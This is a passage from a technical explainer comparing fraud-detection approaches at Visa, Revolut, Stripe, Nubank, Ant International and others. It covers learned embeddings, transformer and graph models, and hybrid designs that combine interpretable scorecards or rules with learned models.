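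Suppose a network has summarised a card's history as (1, 0.5), and its rows for three merchants are (2, 1) for a grocer, (1.8, 1.2) for a pharmacy and (−1, 2) for a jeweller. The network multiplies matching numbers and adds the products, which gives scores of 2.5, 2.4 and 0. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 50%, 46% and 4%. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened, so it is 0.7 if the next purchase is at the grocer and 3.2 if it is at the jeweller. After each purchase, training shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty.

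When merchants appear after similar transaction histories, training shifts their embeddings in similar ways, and they end up close together. *TREASURE*, a paper on one of Visa's models, plots the model's merchant embeddings. Shops in continental Europe form one cluster and those in the United States and Canada another, with British shops in between. Drug stores are near grocery stores, while wholesale clubs are farther away. This helps fraud detection because a pattern learned at one seller of gift cards can carry over to a similar seller with no labelled fraud.

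The tables can become very large. *TransactionGPT* (2025), a paper on another Visa model, gives the example of 10 million merchants with 128 numbers each, or about 1.3 billion numbers to train. That model uses a formula to assign each merchant a combination of a few rows from a much smaller table. Merchants may share a row, but two will rarely have the same combination. Calculating a probability for every merchant also takes too much computation, since Visa has more than 150 million. TREASURE therefore scores the true merchant against 1,024 random ones, which it reuses for all the predictions in a batch. Its top-ranked next merchant was correct 14.2% of the time with this method, against 6.0% when each prediction had its own five random merchants.

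Cards and devices come and go too quickly for a fixed table of embeddings to suit them well. A model can instead calculate the embedding of each card or device from the payments made with it, so that the embedding changes with each new payment.

### Sequence models

Recurrent networks, the older kind of sequence model, process payments one at a time and keep a fixed-length running summary. In *Sequence Classification for Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Jurgovsky, Granitzer and colleagues (2018) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also learns how much of the old summary to keep at each step. It did better than a random forest on in-person payments. Both methods improved strongly when the researchers added hand-built aggregates, so this early result gave no reason to drop engineered features.

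Newer models mostly use the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which compares the current payment directly with every earlier one. The network calculates a list q from the current payment and two lists, k and v, from each earlier payment. The share of attention that earlier payment i receives is

aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

and the output is the sum of the v lists, each weighted by its share. Suppose that before the €180 headphones order the card paid €1 to a charity 40 minutes ago, bought groceries this morning and paid rent last week. If the match scores q·k are 3, 1 and 0, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the charity payment dominates the summary. Nobody has to specify that tiny charity payments matter, because training adjusts the calculations that produce the lists.

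*TREASURE* compares transformer and recurrent networks inside the same model. On Visa's in-house measure of abnormal payment detection, the transformer version beat the deployed system by 111%, the LSTM by 44% and another recurrent design by 40%. The margin suggests that the choice of sequence model matters about as much as whether to use one.

The network also needs to represent time, since the order of payments alone doesn't distinguish four in a minute from four in a month. TransactionGPT adds the gap since the previous payment, the day of the week, the day of the month, the month and the year as fields. Revolut's model converts a gap of t seconds into 8·ln(1 + t/8), which gives 6.5 for ten seconds, 49 for an hour and 121 for a year. This spreads out short gaps, where a burst of fraud would show, and squeezes long ones together.

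### Graph networks

A sequence model that handles one card at a time cannot connect ten cards that each made a single normal-looking payment on the same phone. A graph network can, because it represents cards, devices and merchants as points, links any two that appear in the same payment, and passes information along the links.

Suppose cards A, B and C have all been used on device D. B and C have confirmed frauds and a value of 1, while A is new and has a value of 0. In the first round, the device takes the average of its three cards, 0.67. In the second round, card A averages its own 0 with the device's 0.67 and rises to 0.33, although its own activity isn't suspicious. A real graph network passes lists of numbers and learns their weights in training, so a shared device can count for more than a shared supermarket.

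An analyst could get nearly the same result here with an engineered feature, the number of confirmed frauds on the device. The graph network has a clearer advantage on longer paths, such as from a card to a device to another card to a delivery address, where the number of possible features grows quickly. It can also spread suspicion wrongly, for instance to everyone who shares a hotel's tablet.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a model from the payments company Ant International that combines sequence, graph and tabular data in one network. The model has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task.

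### Training without fraud labels

Fraud labels are scarce and arrive late, but a firm can hide part of any payment's data from a network and train the network to predict it. Pretraining is a long first round of this training, after which the firm adapts the network to detect fraud.

One method is to train a network to predict the next payment. TREASURE predicts sixteen attributes of it, and for the amount it gives an average and a spread on a logarithmic scale. If it predicts about €30 on a card, which is 3.4 in logarithms, with a spread of 0.8, a payment of €180 lies 2.2 spreads above the average. A payment at least that large has a chance of about 1%, so the system has a warning sign before anyone has reported a fraud. *CADENCE* lists Visa, Nubank and Featurespace among the firms that pretrain on consumer payment sequences in this way. Nubank combines the result with its existing engineered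 features. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) uses a variant that contrasts the earlier part of a payment history with what came afterwards. Another method, which Revolut uses, is to blank out fields anywhere in a history and train the network to restore them.

In tests at Ant International, a pretrained model with only 25% of the labels had higher average precision and higher recall at 0.5% than a version trained from scratch on all of them. This supports the claim that pretraining makes up for scarce labels, at least for a company with a very large stock of unlabelled payments. Ant has also run the model on live payments for four months.

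### Revolut's PRAGMA

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of such a model. Revolut and NVIDIA trained it on 24 billion events from 111 countries over 25 months between 2023 and 2025. The events include payments, trades, messages from the bank and navigation within the app, so the history behind a transfer can include what the customer did in the app just before it.

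PRAGMA first converts each event into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. Each field becomes a key, such as "Channel", and a value, such as "email", and carries the time of the event. PRAGMA sorts numbers into percentile bands, with a separate band for zero, so the network cannot distinguish two amounts in the same band. It gives common categories, such as merchant types, one token each and splits free text into pieces, so that "metal plan" becomes "met", "al" and "plan". The vocabulary has about 60 keys and 28,000 values, and an average event takes about nine tokens.

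Three transformers, which Ostroukhov and colleagues call encoders, then process the tokens. The event encoder turns each event into one list of numbers, independently of the other events. The profile encoder does the same for facts about the account, such as its plan, region, balance band and first top-up date. The history encoder combines these lists, for up to 6,500 of the most recent events, into an embedding for the whole record.

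In pretraining, PRAGMA hides 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events and 10% of keys with all their values, and the network has to restore them. It can use later events to fill in earlier ones, but when it scores a payment, the history ends at that payment.

Revolut can adapt the pretrained network to a task in two ways. With a linear probe, it freezes the network and fits a logistic regression to the embedding, which takes a couple of minutes. With LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small corrections to them. For a 1,024 by 1,024 grid of weights, the correction is the product of a 1,024 by 8 grid and an 8 by 1,024 grid, so Revolut trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. LoRA training takes between twelve hours and a few days.

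Revolut publishes only relative changes because it treats the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. The table shows the results for fraud, which Revolut calls "external fraud". The first two columns of results compare the fine-tuned model with Revolut's existing task-specific model, and the last two compare it with a linear probe on the same network.

| Parameters | Precision, against existing model | Recall, against existing model | Precision, against linear probe | Recall, against linear probe |
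|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | +0.3% | +33.4% | +30.8% | +27.4% |
| 100 million | +12.3% | +66.4% | +29.8% | +24.5% |
| 1 billion | +16.7% | +64.7% | +23.8% | +13.3% |

For example, if the existing model caught 30 of every 100 frauds, the largest version would catch 49. The existing model's recall can't have been above about 60%, because the middle-sized version's recall would then have exceeded 100%.

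The gain is real, but it is hard to convert into recall at a fixed number of alerts. The number of alerts equals the frauds caught divided by the precision, so if both figures come from the same cut-off, the largest version raised 41% more alerts than the existing model (1.647 ÷ 1.167 = 1.41). With the same number of alerts, its gain in recall would probably be between 17% and 65%.

Fine-tuning clearly beats a linear probe. The figures imply that a probe on the largest network would have caught about 45% more fraud than the existing model, but with about 6% lower precision. A simple scorer on learned representations therefore isn't an obvious improvement here, and some of the accuracy comes from letting the opaque part of the model adapt to fraud.

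Two further experiments help show where the gain comes from. For the 100-million version, fine-tuning the pretrained network gave 8% better precision and 17% better recall than training the same network from scratch, so pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement. For the smallest version, adding the account profile, which consists of facts any analyst could name, to the event history raised precision by 47% and recall by 86%. If those figures are comparable with those in the table, the smallest model using event history alone would have done roughly 30% worse than Revolut's existing model.

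In real-time use, the most recent events can reach the model late. When the researchers removed the events that might still be in transit, neither precision nor recall fell by more than 0.2%.

PRAGMA gains little on some other tasks. For lifetime value, which here means the chance that a user will bring in a gross profit, the largest version improved on the existing model by 1.8% in AUC-PR and 2.6% in AUC-ROC, and the smallest was slightly worse. These users often have only a couple of weeks of history, which gives a sequence model little data.

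PRAGMA did much worse on money laundering. Its F0.5, which combines precision and recall but favours precision, was 47.1% below that of Revolut's production model. Ostroukhov and colleagues say this is because the production model already had plenty of labelled data and uses features that connect different customers, while PRAGMA processes each customer's history in isolation. The test used a linear probe, so fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap, but fine-tuning couldn't have supplied the missing connections between customers. The result supports the argument for graphs and weakens the idea that a single pretrained model can take over every task.

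### Results from Stripe, Visa and JPMorganChase

Stripe's best-known result concerns card testing, in which criminals attempt small payments through a shop's checkout to find which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe said in May 2025 that a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised detection of these attacks on large businesses by 64%, compared with its earlier specialised models. *Stripe's foundation model for payments* (ashyadav, 2025) gives the detection rates as 59% before and 97% after, which means the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%.

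The announcement omits how many genuine payments the new model flagged. Card testing is a favourable case for a sequence model, since an attack consists of many similar attempts close together. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Stripe's more detailed numbers show large gains for its biggest users, while elsewhere the model performs about as well as the older systems or slightly worse.

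Visa's study is larger, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers trained TREASURE on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders and tested it on the month after the training and validation periods. The 111% improvement is relative to Visa's existing system, on a measure Visa doesn't disclose. The target is a flag for abnormal behavior, which may not match confirmed fraud. TREASURE was trained to predict that flag and the next payment at the same time, so the study doesn't test learning without labels.

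The same network, trained only to detect abnormal payments, outperformed the deployed system by 96%. The extra prediction tasks therefore improved the result by about 8%, and most of the advantage came from fitting a modern sequence model to raw payments. The weighting of the tasks also matters. When the researchers weighted every task equally, detection fell 82% below the deployed system. Visa was still working towards full production use when the paper appeared.

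TransactionGPT improved on a Visa production model by 22% on an anomaly detection metric that the paper calls business-critical. Its inputs for that task included about 400 engineered features, and its training sequences were only eight payments long. The result is good evidence that learned representations add something to engineered features, but it gives little indication of whether they could replace them. Visa similarly describes its large transaction models as a way to "accelerate and amplify" traditional fraud models.

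JPMorganChase has gone furthest in combining tasks. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that the bank trained one model on up to 400 billion tokens of card, wire and ACH (American interbank transfer) data. The model beat the bank's own task-specific models by up to 85.5% on card fraud, 27.4% on ACH fraud and 22.8% on predicting whether a failed payment would succeed on a retry. Because 85.5% is a maximum, the typical gain on card fraud is presumably lower, and the smaller gain on ACH fraud shows how much the benefit varies between payment types.

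Sardine, a fraud-prevention company, pretrained a model on card transactions without fraud labels, then fed the model's learned representations into its existing production model. It reports that the combination caught 24% to 35% more fraud at the same share of flagged transactions, which is the comparison fraud teams need. Sardine has a commercial interest in the result, but it warns that others may not easily get the same gains.

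### Nameless dimensions, computing cost and data

Supporters of learned representations have to accept that the individual numbers have no names. If an analyst learned that the 600th of the 1,024 numbers in PRAGMA's largest version had raised a score, they would not know what to ask the cardholder. Plots like Visa's maps of merchants help engineers check that an embedding is sensible overall, but they don't explain why the system blocked the headphones order. Mistakes are also harder to find, because an accident of the training data, like the play.google.com address that counted as a sign of a harmless Android app, would not show up under a recognisable name.

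The cost of training is a fairly weak objection to learned representations. PRAGMA's largest version took about two weeks on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or roughly 10,750 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $32,000, a small sum for a bank, although it leaves out failed experiments and the engineers' time. The best versions of TransactionGPT needed between 362 and 712 hours on older chips. Scoring is a tighter constraint, because the model has to run on every payment and return an answer within a fraction of a second. TREASURE limits each history to 512 transactions for this reason. TransactionGPT takes about 2.5 times as long when it also processes the engineered features of past payments, though it stays within Visa's time limit.

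Data is the hardest requirement to meet. TREASURE kept improving as the researchers added cardholders, while the gains from making the network bigger levelled off. Its six billion transactions are about 2% of what Visa handles in a year. Mastercard is training its own model on billions of transactions and plans to use hundreds of billions. Dubach, in *Inside PRAGMA*, thinks banks' reliance on hand-built features is a mistake, but adds that almost no team has the data, the chips or the political support to change it. A small bank could buy scores or embeddings from a larger company, but its analysts would then depend on a representation they can neither read nor retrain.

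A long history can also mislead a model. Paolo Baldriga, a consultant whom The Stack interviewed about Stripe, warned that years of outdated fraud patterns could skew predictions and cause both missed fraud and false alarms. Katharine Wooller of the technology supplier Softcat suggested that attackers might plant misleading data to corrupt a model. Fraudsters can try this against any fitted model, including a scorecard, but the damage is harder to notice in a learned representation of a thousand unnamed numbers. Revolut limits the risk from outdated patterns by training only on recent history, so it has to repeat part of the work as customers and fraudsters change.

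## Hybrid designs that combine an interpretable and a learned part in one score

Some researchers start from black-box models and try to make them explainable, while others start from readable models and try to make them more accurate. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues call this a technology race and argue that banks needn't wait for the outcome, because combining the two kinds of model already gives them a workable fraud system. In their view, a bank can use a black box for a task if nobody needs its reasons to investigate a payment or take legal action. Three of the four researchers worked for Quinten, the consultancy that built the hybrid they tested, so they had an interest in this conclusion.

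In a hybrid design, the learned part can correct a scorecard, supply extra inputs, run after hand-written rules, or help analysts find new rules and then take no part in the scoring.

### A scorecard with a learned correction

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a lending model that starts with an ordinary scorecard. Its logistic regression, fitted to weight-of-evidence inputs, gives each applicant a probability p_LR. For every past applicant the researchers then calculate a residual, which is the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for none) minus p_LR. Boosted trees learn to predict these residuals, and the final score adds part of the prediction back:

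p = p_LR + a(x) · r(x)

Here r(x) is the predicted residual and a(x) sets how much of it to apply. a(x) is largest when the scorecard is least certain. With the settings the researchers chose on one of their datasets, a(x) is 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p_LR(1 − p_LR), so it rises from 0.2 when p_LR is near 0 or 1 to 0.8 when p_LR is 0.5. A last step rescales the results to match observed default rates.

The researchers also calculate how much of each score comes from the scorecard:

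ρ = p_LR / (p_LR + |a(x) · r(x)|)

One hybrid design classifies a score by ρ, the scorecard's share of it. The score is fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9, partially interpretable from 0.7 to 0.9, and driven by machine learning below 0.7. Suppose the scorecard gives an applicant a 40% chance of default and the trees predict a residual of −0.15. The residual has a weight of 0.78, so the correction is −0.12 and the final probability is 28%. ρ is 0.77, which makes the score partially interpretable. A loan officer can explain the 40% from the scorecard's points, but not the 12 percentage points that the trees took off.

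The researchers tested the model on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. Its AUC-ROC was 0.776, which was 0.057 above logistic regression and 0.001 above XGBoost. A lender would therefore lose no accuracy by using the hybrid instead of XGBoost, but the scorecard explains most of the score for only a small group of borrowers.

| Interpretable share ρ | Share of borrowers | Default rate |
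|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 6.3% | 69.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 28.6% | 33.4% |
| Below 0.7 | 65.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers see the top row as encouraging, because the borrowers most likely to be refused are the ones whose scores are easiest to justify. They admit that the formula partly guarantees this result, because a high p_LR makes ρ high unless the correction is very large. The value of ρ also depends on which outcome the lender predicts. For a borrower with a 5% chance of default and a correction of 3 percentage points, ρ is 0.63, which puts the score in the opaque region. If the lender predicted repayment instead, p_LR would be 95% and ρ would be 0.97.

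### Who gets an opaque score

A second test used a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The hybrid model predicted whether a person had a bank account, as a stand-in for whether a digital lender would consider them at all. Its AUC-ROC was 0.869, compared with 0.854 for logistic regression and 0.873 for XGBoost. The survey has no data on loan defaults or fraud, so these results are only indirect evidence about fraud scoring.

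About 59% of people in the test data fell into the opaque region, but the share varied widely between groups. It was 66% for rural respondents and 48% for urban ones, and 68% for people with primary education or less compared with 36% for those with more. The share was 22 percentage points higher for Ugandans than for Kenyans, and almost identical for men and women.

The formula probably causes some of these gaps, since groups with few bank accounts have a low p_LR and so tend to have a low ρ. But it can't be the whole cause, because the model predicted that women had accounts at less than half the rate of men, yet women were no more likely to get an opaque score.

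The correction used mostly the same inputs as the scorecard, including access to a mobile phone, age and country, but let their effects depend on one another. The scorecard raises every Kenyan's score by the same amount because more people in Kenya have accounts. This overstates the chances of having an account for some Kenyans whose other answers are atypical, and the trees lower their scores. The learned correction therefore mostly captured interactions that an analyst might write as features by hand.

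A fraud team would need a better measure than ρ, but it could then run the same audit on refused payments to check whether, for example, new customers are less likely than established ones to get a refusal that staff can explain.

### Why the interpretable share fails when fraud is rare

If the scorecard gives a payment a fraud probability of 0.005, five times the average, and the trees add 0.05, the final probability is 0.055 and ρ is 0.005/0.055, or 0.09. Whenever the correction raises the score, ρ is the scorecard's probability divided by the final one. A payment with a final score of 0.5 would therefore count as fully interpretable only if the scorecard had given it at least 0.45. Scorecards seldom give such high probabilities when 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so almost every fraud that the system catches would fall in the opaque region.

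The weight a(x) also gives the trees the least influence when the scorecard is confident, even if the scorecard is wrong. At a p_LR of 0.005, a(x) is only 0.21, so even if the trees were certain that the payment was fraudulent, they could raise its probability to no more than about 0.22. A payment to which the scorecard alone gave 0.25 would still rank higher. The trees can therefore do little to correct the scorecard when it confidently misses a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary shopping.

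These figures assume that the scorecard gives true probabilities, but the researchers fitted theirs with extra weight on the rarer outcome, a common way to handle unbalanced data. At a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000, giving both classes equal total weight would raise the scorecard's 0.005 to about 0.83. If the correction stayed at 0.05, ρ would rise from 0.09 to 0.94, although the model would be no easier to read.

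Log-odds would be a better scale for ρ, but the researchers leave that version to future work. For fraud, it would also help to measure from the average payment, so that the scorecard's share is not inflated by the fact that most payments are genuine. In the example, the scorecard raises the log-odds by 1.61, as much as a new device did in the two-flag scorecard, and the trees add another 2.45. The scorecard's share is then 40%, which better describes a payment that both parts scored as suspicious.

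### Small trees as scorecard inputs

In *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022) proposed penalised logistic tree regression, which uses trees to find useful thresholds and combinations, then gives each one its own weight in a logistic regression. This design avoids a separate opaque correction.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the method in two steps. The first step uses trees with one or two splits to create yes-or-no features. A one-split tree on the payment amount might give "amount above €150". A two-split tree adds a feature for cases where the more informative input is below its threshold and the other is above its own, such as "ordinary amount and new device". The second step fits a logistic regression to the original inputs and all the new features, with a penalty on the weights to prevent overfitting.

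This method would correct the two-flag scorecard from earlier, which scored payments with both a new device and an unusual amount too high. The amount is the more informative flag in that data, so the method would create the feature "ordinary amount and new device". Without the penalty, the regression would give a weight of 4.08 to an unusual amount, −1.10 to a new device and 3.64 to the new feature. These weights reproduce all four true fraud rates without an analyst having to identify the pair of flags.

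The result is a little harder to read than the hand-built version. A new device lowers the risk only when the amount is unusual, and raises it by 3.64 − 1.10 = 2.54 when the amount is ordinary, but an analyst who looks only at the device weight would conclude that a new device makes fraud less likely. With a hundred inputs the method could create thousands of overlapping features, so readability depends on how many of them the penalty removes.

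On simulated data and four real datasets of loan defaults, Dumitrescu and colleagues found the method significantly more accurate than logistic regression and competitive with a random forest. However, two-split trees can't express combinations of three or more signs, and loan defaults are much more common than payment fraud. The method is still easier to defend to an auditor than a residual correction, because every part of the score has a name and a weight.

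### Learned and engineered inputs in one model

Neither of those designs uses raw payment histories. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model built by the Brazilian digital bank Nubank that uses both these histories and the engineered features. Nubank uses it to predict credit defaults, and the published results do not cover fraud.

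The production baseline was a LightGBM model with 291 engineered features, including average spending over set periods and credit bureau scores. For nuFormer, Braithwaite and colleagues turn each transaction into a short series of tokens. They use one token each for whether money came in or went out, the amount (in 21 bands), the month, the day and the weekday, and a few for the written description. A transformer with about 330 million parameters learns to predict the next token, and its internal state at the end of a customer's transaction history becomes that customer's embedding.

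They compared three ways of combining the embedding with the features:

- In early fusion, the pretrained transformer stays as it is, and a second model uses its embeddings and the engineered features as inputs.
- In late fusion, the bank first adapts the transformer to predict defaults, using 20% of the data, and then fits LightGBM to the adapted embeddings and the features on the rest.
- In joint fusion, the transformer and the part that handles the features train together.

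Boosted trees don't work with joint fusion, because training the transformer requires calculating how the final error would change if a number in the embedding moved slightly. A tree only compares that number with a cut-off, so a slight change usually leaves the tree's output the same and occasionally makes it jump. Nubank therefore replaced LightGBM with a neural network, though it took considerable work to get the network to match LightGBM on the engineered features alone.

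Late fusion improved AUC-ROC by 0.97% over the baseline and joint fusion by 1.25%. These are relative gains, so joint fusion would raise a baseline of 0.800 to 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues describe this as three times the gain from a typical model launch with a significant business effect. Nubank now uses nuFormer for over 100 million customers. A separate test on 10 million rows measured how much each part contributes.

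| Version | AUC-ROC compared with joint fusion |
|---|---|
| Embedding alone | −2.83% |
| Engineered features alone | −0.96% |
| Early fusion | −0.51% |

The engineered features alone outperformed the embedding alone, partly because they included bureau scores, which transaction histories don't contain. But the two overlapped heavily, and Nubank could remove 90% of the transaction features that the embedding made redundant without losing accuracy.

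Some inputs still have names, so the bank can check and report their values, but it can't easily say how each one affected the score. A customer's average spending and the embedding come from the same purchases, so one can't change without the other, and there is no natural way to divide the effect on the score between them. A bank that deletes the redundant features also loses facts that staff could have used to explain a decision, so it may be worth continuing to calculate them for display even when the model doesn't need them.

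Learned inputs also require different checks for errors. Nubank compares its records with earlier snapshots to make sure the model uses only information the bank had at the time. It found that early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases were changing the dates of past transactions, which leaked future information into the training data. In a scorecard, somebody might have noticed the leak from an implausibly large weight on a named feature.

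A fraud team would also have to change the timing. Nubank scores its customers once a day, in a run of about five hours on 60 graphics chips. If a bank fed a daily embedding into its fraud model, the embedding would miss the headphone buyer's four payments in the past hour, and the engineered velocity count would have to capture them. Sardine reported feeding learned representations into an existing production model, which is closer to what a fraud team needs.

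### Rules around a learned score

The most familiar hybrid adds rules around an unchanged learned model. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024) report in *RIFF* that many financial institutions use rules as their only fraud system, while others use them alongside a model. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system at Ant International that checks each payment against rules and a blacklist before calculating features and scoring it with a model. Rules can also act after the model by setting different cut-offs for different kinds of payment.

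The table shows how an invented online shop might treat five payments, with a standard cut-off of 75 on Stripe's 0-to-99 scale.

| Payment | Score | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 68 | None | Approved |
| Headphones, card on the blocklist | 12 | Refuse the card | Refused |
| Office chairs, trusted business customer | 92 | Approve the customer | Approved |
| Gift card | 68 | Refuse gift cards from 55 | Refused |
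| Groceries | 80 | Refuse groceries from 85 | Approved |

In the second and third rows, the rules completely override the model's score. This can be sensible, since the shop may know that the business customer places a large order every September. However, a thief who takes over the trusted customer's account also benefits from the allow list.

The rules in the last two rows change what the score means. Refusing gift-card payments that score 55 or more has the same effect as adding 20 points to every gift-card payment and keeping the standard cut-off. If an analyst added those points in a scorecard, a model validator would have a new feature to examine. The validator may not notice the same change when it is made as a threshold on a settings page, even if the threshold applies to a country instead of a product.

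Rules can also make a learned score look more interpretable than it is. Suppose a rule refuses a payment if the product is a gift card, the customer is new and the score is at least 55. Staff could truthfully tell a refused customer that the shop is careful with gift cards for new customers. But if the shop approves most new customers who buy gift cards, it refused this one because of the score, which the rule doesn't explain.

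The combination is also hard to evaluate. Suppose the rules block 400 of 1,000 frauds and the model catches 300 of the remaining 600. The system's recall is 70%, and the model's recall on the payments it scores is 50%. Neither figure shows how many of the first 400 the model would have caught without the rules. To find out, the firm must also score blocked payments, without acting on those scores. The model may do badly on them, because blocked payments produce no chargebacks and it may have had few labelled examples of that fraud. If the firm deletes an old rule because the pattern seems to have disappeared, the fraud may return, and the model may miss it because it was never trained on that pattern.

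### Quinten's cheque system

Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe a more deliberate division of work in the system that Quinten built to detect cheque fraud at the French bank Banque Populaire Rives de Paris. The bank's fraud team could handle at most 30 alerts a day. Only three people knew the exact rules behind the alerts, because the bank feared the rules would leak to fraudsters.

Quinten started with 300 patterns in cheque deposit data and cut them to 130 after talking to the bank's experts. An algorithm searched for rules made of a few patterns each, then for the combination of rules that best balanced precision and recall, with more weight on recall. The rules decide which deposits to flag. A separate black-box score ranks the flagged deposits so that investigators see the riskiest first.

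On three months of later data, the system had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 5.6%, or about 18 alerts for every fraud it caught. Fraud made up only 0.1% of deposits, so this is a useful result for a team that checks each alert by hand. The researchers excluded deposits below a set amount as not worth investigating, so the recall doesn't cover small frauds.

Investigators have a readable reason for every alert that a rule raises. However, on a day with more than 30 alerts, the black-box score determines which ones they reach, and they have no readable reason for that selection.

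When the team has spare capacity, the bank can add deposits that no rule flagged if their score is above a very high threshold. These alerts take longer to investigate because nobody can say what triggered them. A rising number of them suggests that fraudsters have found something the rules don't cover, because Quinten's design keeps updating the score as new labels arrive while the rules stay fixed. The bank then learns new rules from recent data. This seems the best use of a black box in the design, since it shows the analysts where to look without permanently replacing their rules.

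### Rules drawn from trees

Martins and colleagues developed RIFF, a method for producing rules that keep false alarms low. It first trains decision trees on past payments. The conditions along each path through a tree become a candidate rule, such as "amount above €150, new device and more than three attempts in the past hour".

RIFF then picks rules one at a time, using data it didn't use to grow the trees. Each time, it takes the rule with the highest precision among payments that no earlier rule covers. Suppose rule A matches 40 frauds and 10 genuine payments, rule B matches 50 of each, and rule C matches 15 of each. RIFF picks A first because its precision is 80%, compared with 50% for B and C. If 30 of B's frauds and 10 of its genuine payments also match A, B has only 20 frauds and 40 genuine payments left. Its precision falls to 33% while C's stays at 50%, so RIFF picks C next. It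 stops when the rules together reach a chosen false-positive rate.

The researchers tested the rules on 3.5 million real transactions from a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Fraud caught | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tuned by data scientists | 15.8% | 13 |
| RIFF with one ordinary decision tree | 36.2% | 18 |
| RIFF with trees trained to avoid overlap | 38.2% | 3.4 |
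| LightGBM | 53.1% | Not applicable |

Between three and four rules caught more than twice as much fraud as the hand-tuned set, and LightGBM caught 39% more than those rules. The gap was similar on a synthetic dataset of bank-account fraud, where the best RIFF rules caught 18.4% of the fraud and LightGBM caught 25.2%. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to maintain rules, but they also show how much fraud detection is lost in exchange for readability.

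In the private dataset, 7% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, the 3.4-rule version would have a precision of about 74%. If 1 in 1,000 transactions were fraudulent, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%, so the test is weak evidence of how RIFF would perform within a tight alert budget. Rules also give only a yes or no, so adding one can push the false-positive rate past the limit. To compare methods at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, the researchers applied the last rule to a random share of the payments it matched, which a customer would find hard to accept as a reason for a refusal.

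RIFF drops its learned part before it scores payments, so the firm can read the whole scorer. The scorer misses patterns that are too complicated or diffuse to fit into a few paths. The firm also has to repeat the process as fraud changes, although analysts can edit thresholds by hand between runs.

### Rules from fraudsters' choices

Trees are used to find combinations that separate fraud from genuine payments. PaySeqGen, the Ant International system behind the retry rule mentioned earlier, is instead designed to infer what fraudsters prefer to do next. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding preferences that would explain a record of someone's choices.

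PaySeqGen gives each possible next payment a reward, a weighted sum of named features. These features describe the amount, the time since the last attempt, card and device use, and whether earlier attempts failed. Some are combinations, such as switching to a new card on the same device right after the system refuses a payment as too risky. A neural network simulates the fraudster by learning to choose payments with high rewards.

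Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the network. If the combination above appears in 30% of steps in real fraud but 10% of the network's steps, its weight rises. With the published learning rate of 0.03, the first increase is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006. The network then adjusts to the new weights before the next comparison.

To study a real payment history, the researchers compare each payment's reward with the average for 64 alternatives that the system generates for the same moment. When a run of payments scores above this average, the person's behavior fits the model's predictions for fraudsters. One such run was the two-stage burst of retries that the rule describes. High weights on retrying and switching cards after failures pointed to the same pattern.

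A history matches the rule only if each stage has at least two card changes and nearly identical amounts, the amount in the second stage is at least 20% lower than in the first, and every attempt except possibly the last failed. The rule matched 35 of 885 histories that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). Requiring a drop of at least 10% instead raised these rates to 4.86% and 0.31%, and requiring at least 30% lowered them to 3.50% and 0.19%.

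The researchers fixed the criteria before they counted, which makes the 16-fold difference more convincing. The legitimate share is still uncertain because it is based on four cases. If 1 in 1,000 eligible histories ended in fraud, about 98% of the rule's matches would be legitimate, so the rule would work better as one sign in a scorecard than as a reason to block a payment.

Ant mainly uses PaySeqGen to generate artificial fraud histories as extra training examples. In a 30-day test on live traffic, these raised the recall of two production detectors, measured on the riskiest 2% of payments, from 40.7% to 43.9% and from 41.8% to 44.6%. The company identified 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. In offline tests, the examples improved sequence and graph models but had almost no effect on XGBoost, which receives only summaries of each history.

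Ant also shows analysts cues based on the learned reward. These cues describe how closely a history matches the fraudsters' preferences. A separate detector calculates the risk score, so the cues can help an analyst find suspicious payments but do not explain the score.

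## Hybrid designs that score with one model and explain with another

Like Ant, some firms score with the most accurate model they have and use a separate method to explain the result to staff. The explanation comes after the score, so it doesn't make detection worse. In a small test on synthetic bank transactions, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) reported a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 both with and without the explanation layer. How useful the reasons are depends on what the firm means by "explanation", a word people use for three different things.

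### Attributions, surrogates and panels of heuristics

A feature attribution divides the model's score among its inputs. A surrogate model is a second, readable model trained to reproduce the first model's scores. A panel of heuristics is a list of warning signs, such as a new device or four payments in an hour, that the system computes from the payment itself and displays next to the score.

Many firms already run hand-written rules alongside the model, so they could easily add a panel that lists the triggered rules beside the score. But the list would be the same if the firm replaced the model with a completely different one, so it can't describe how the model reached its score.

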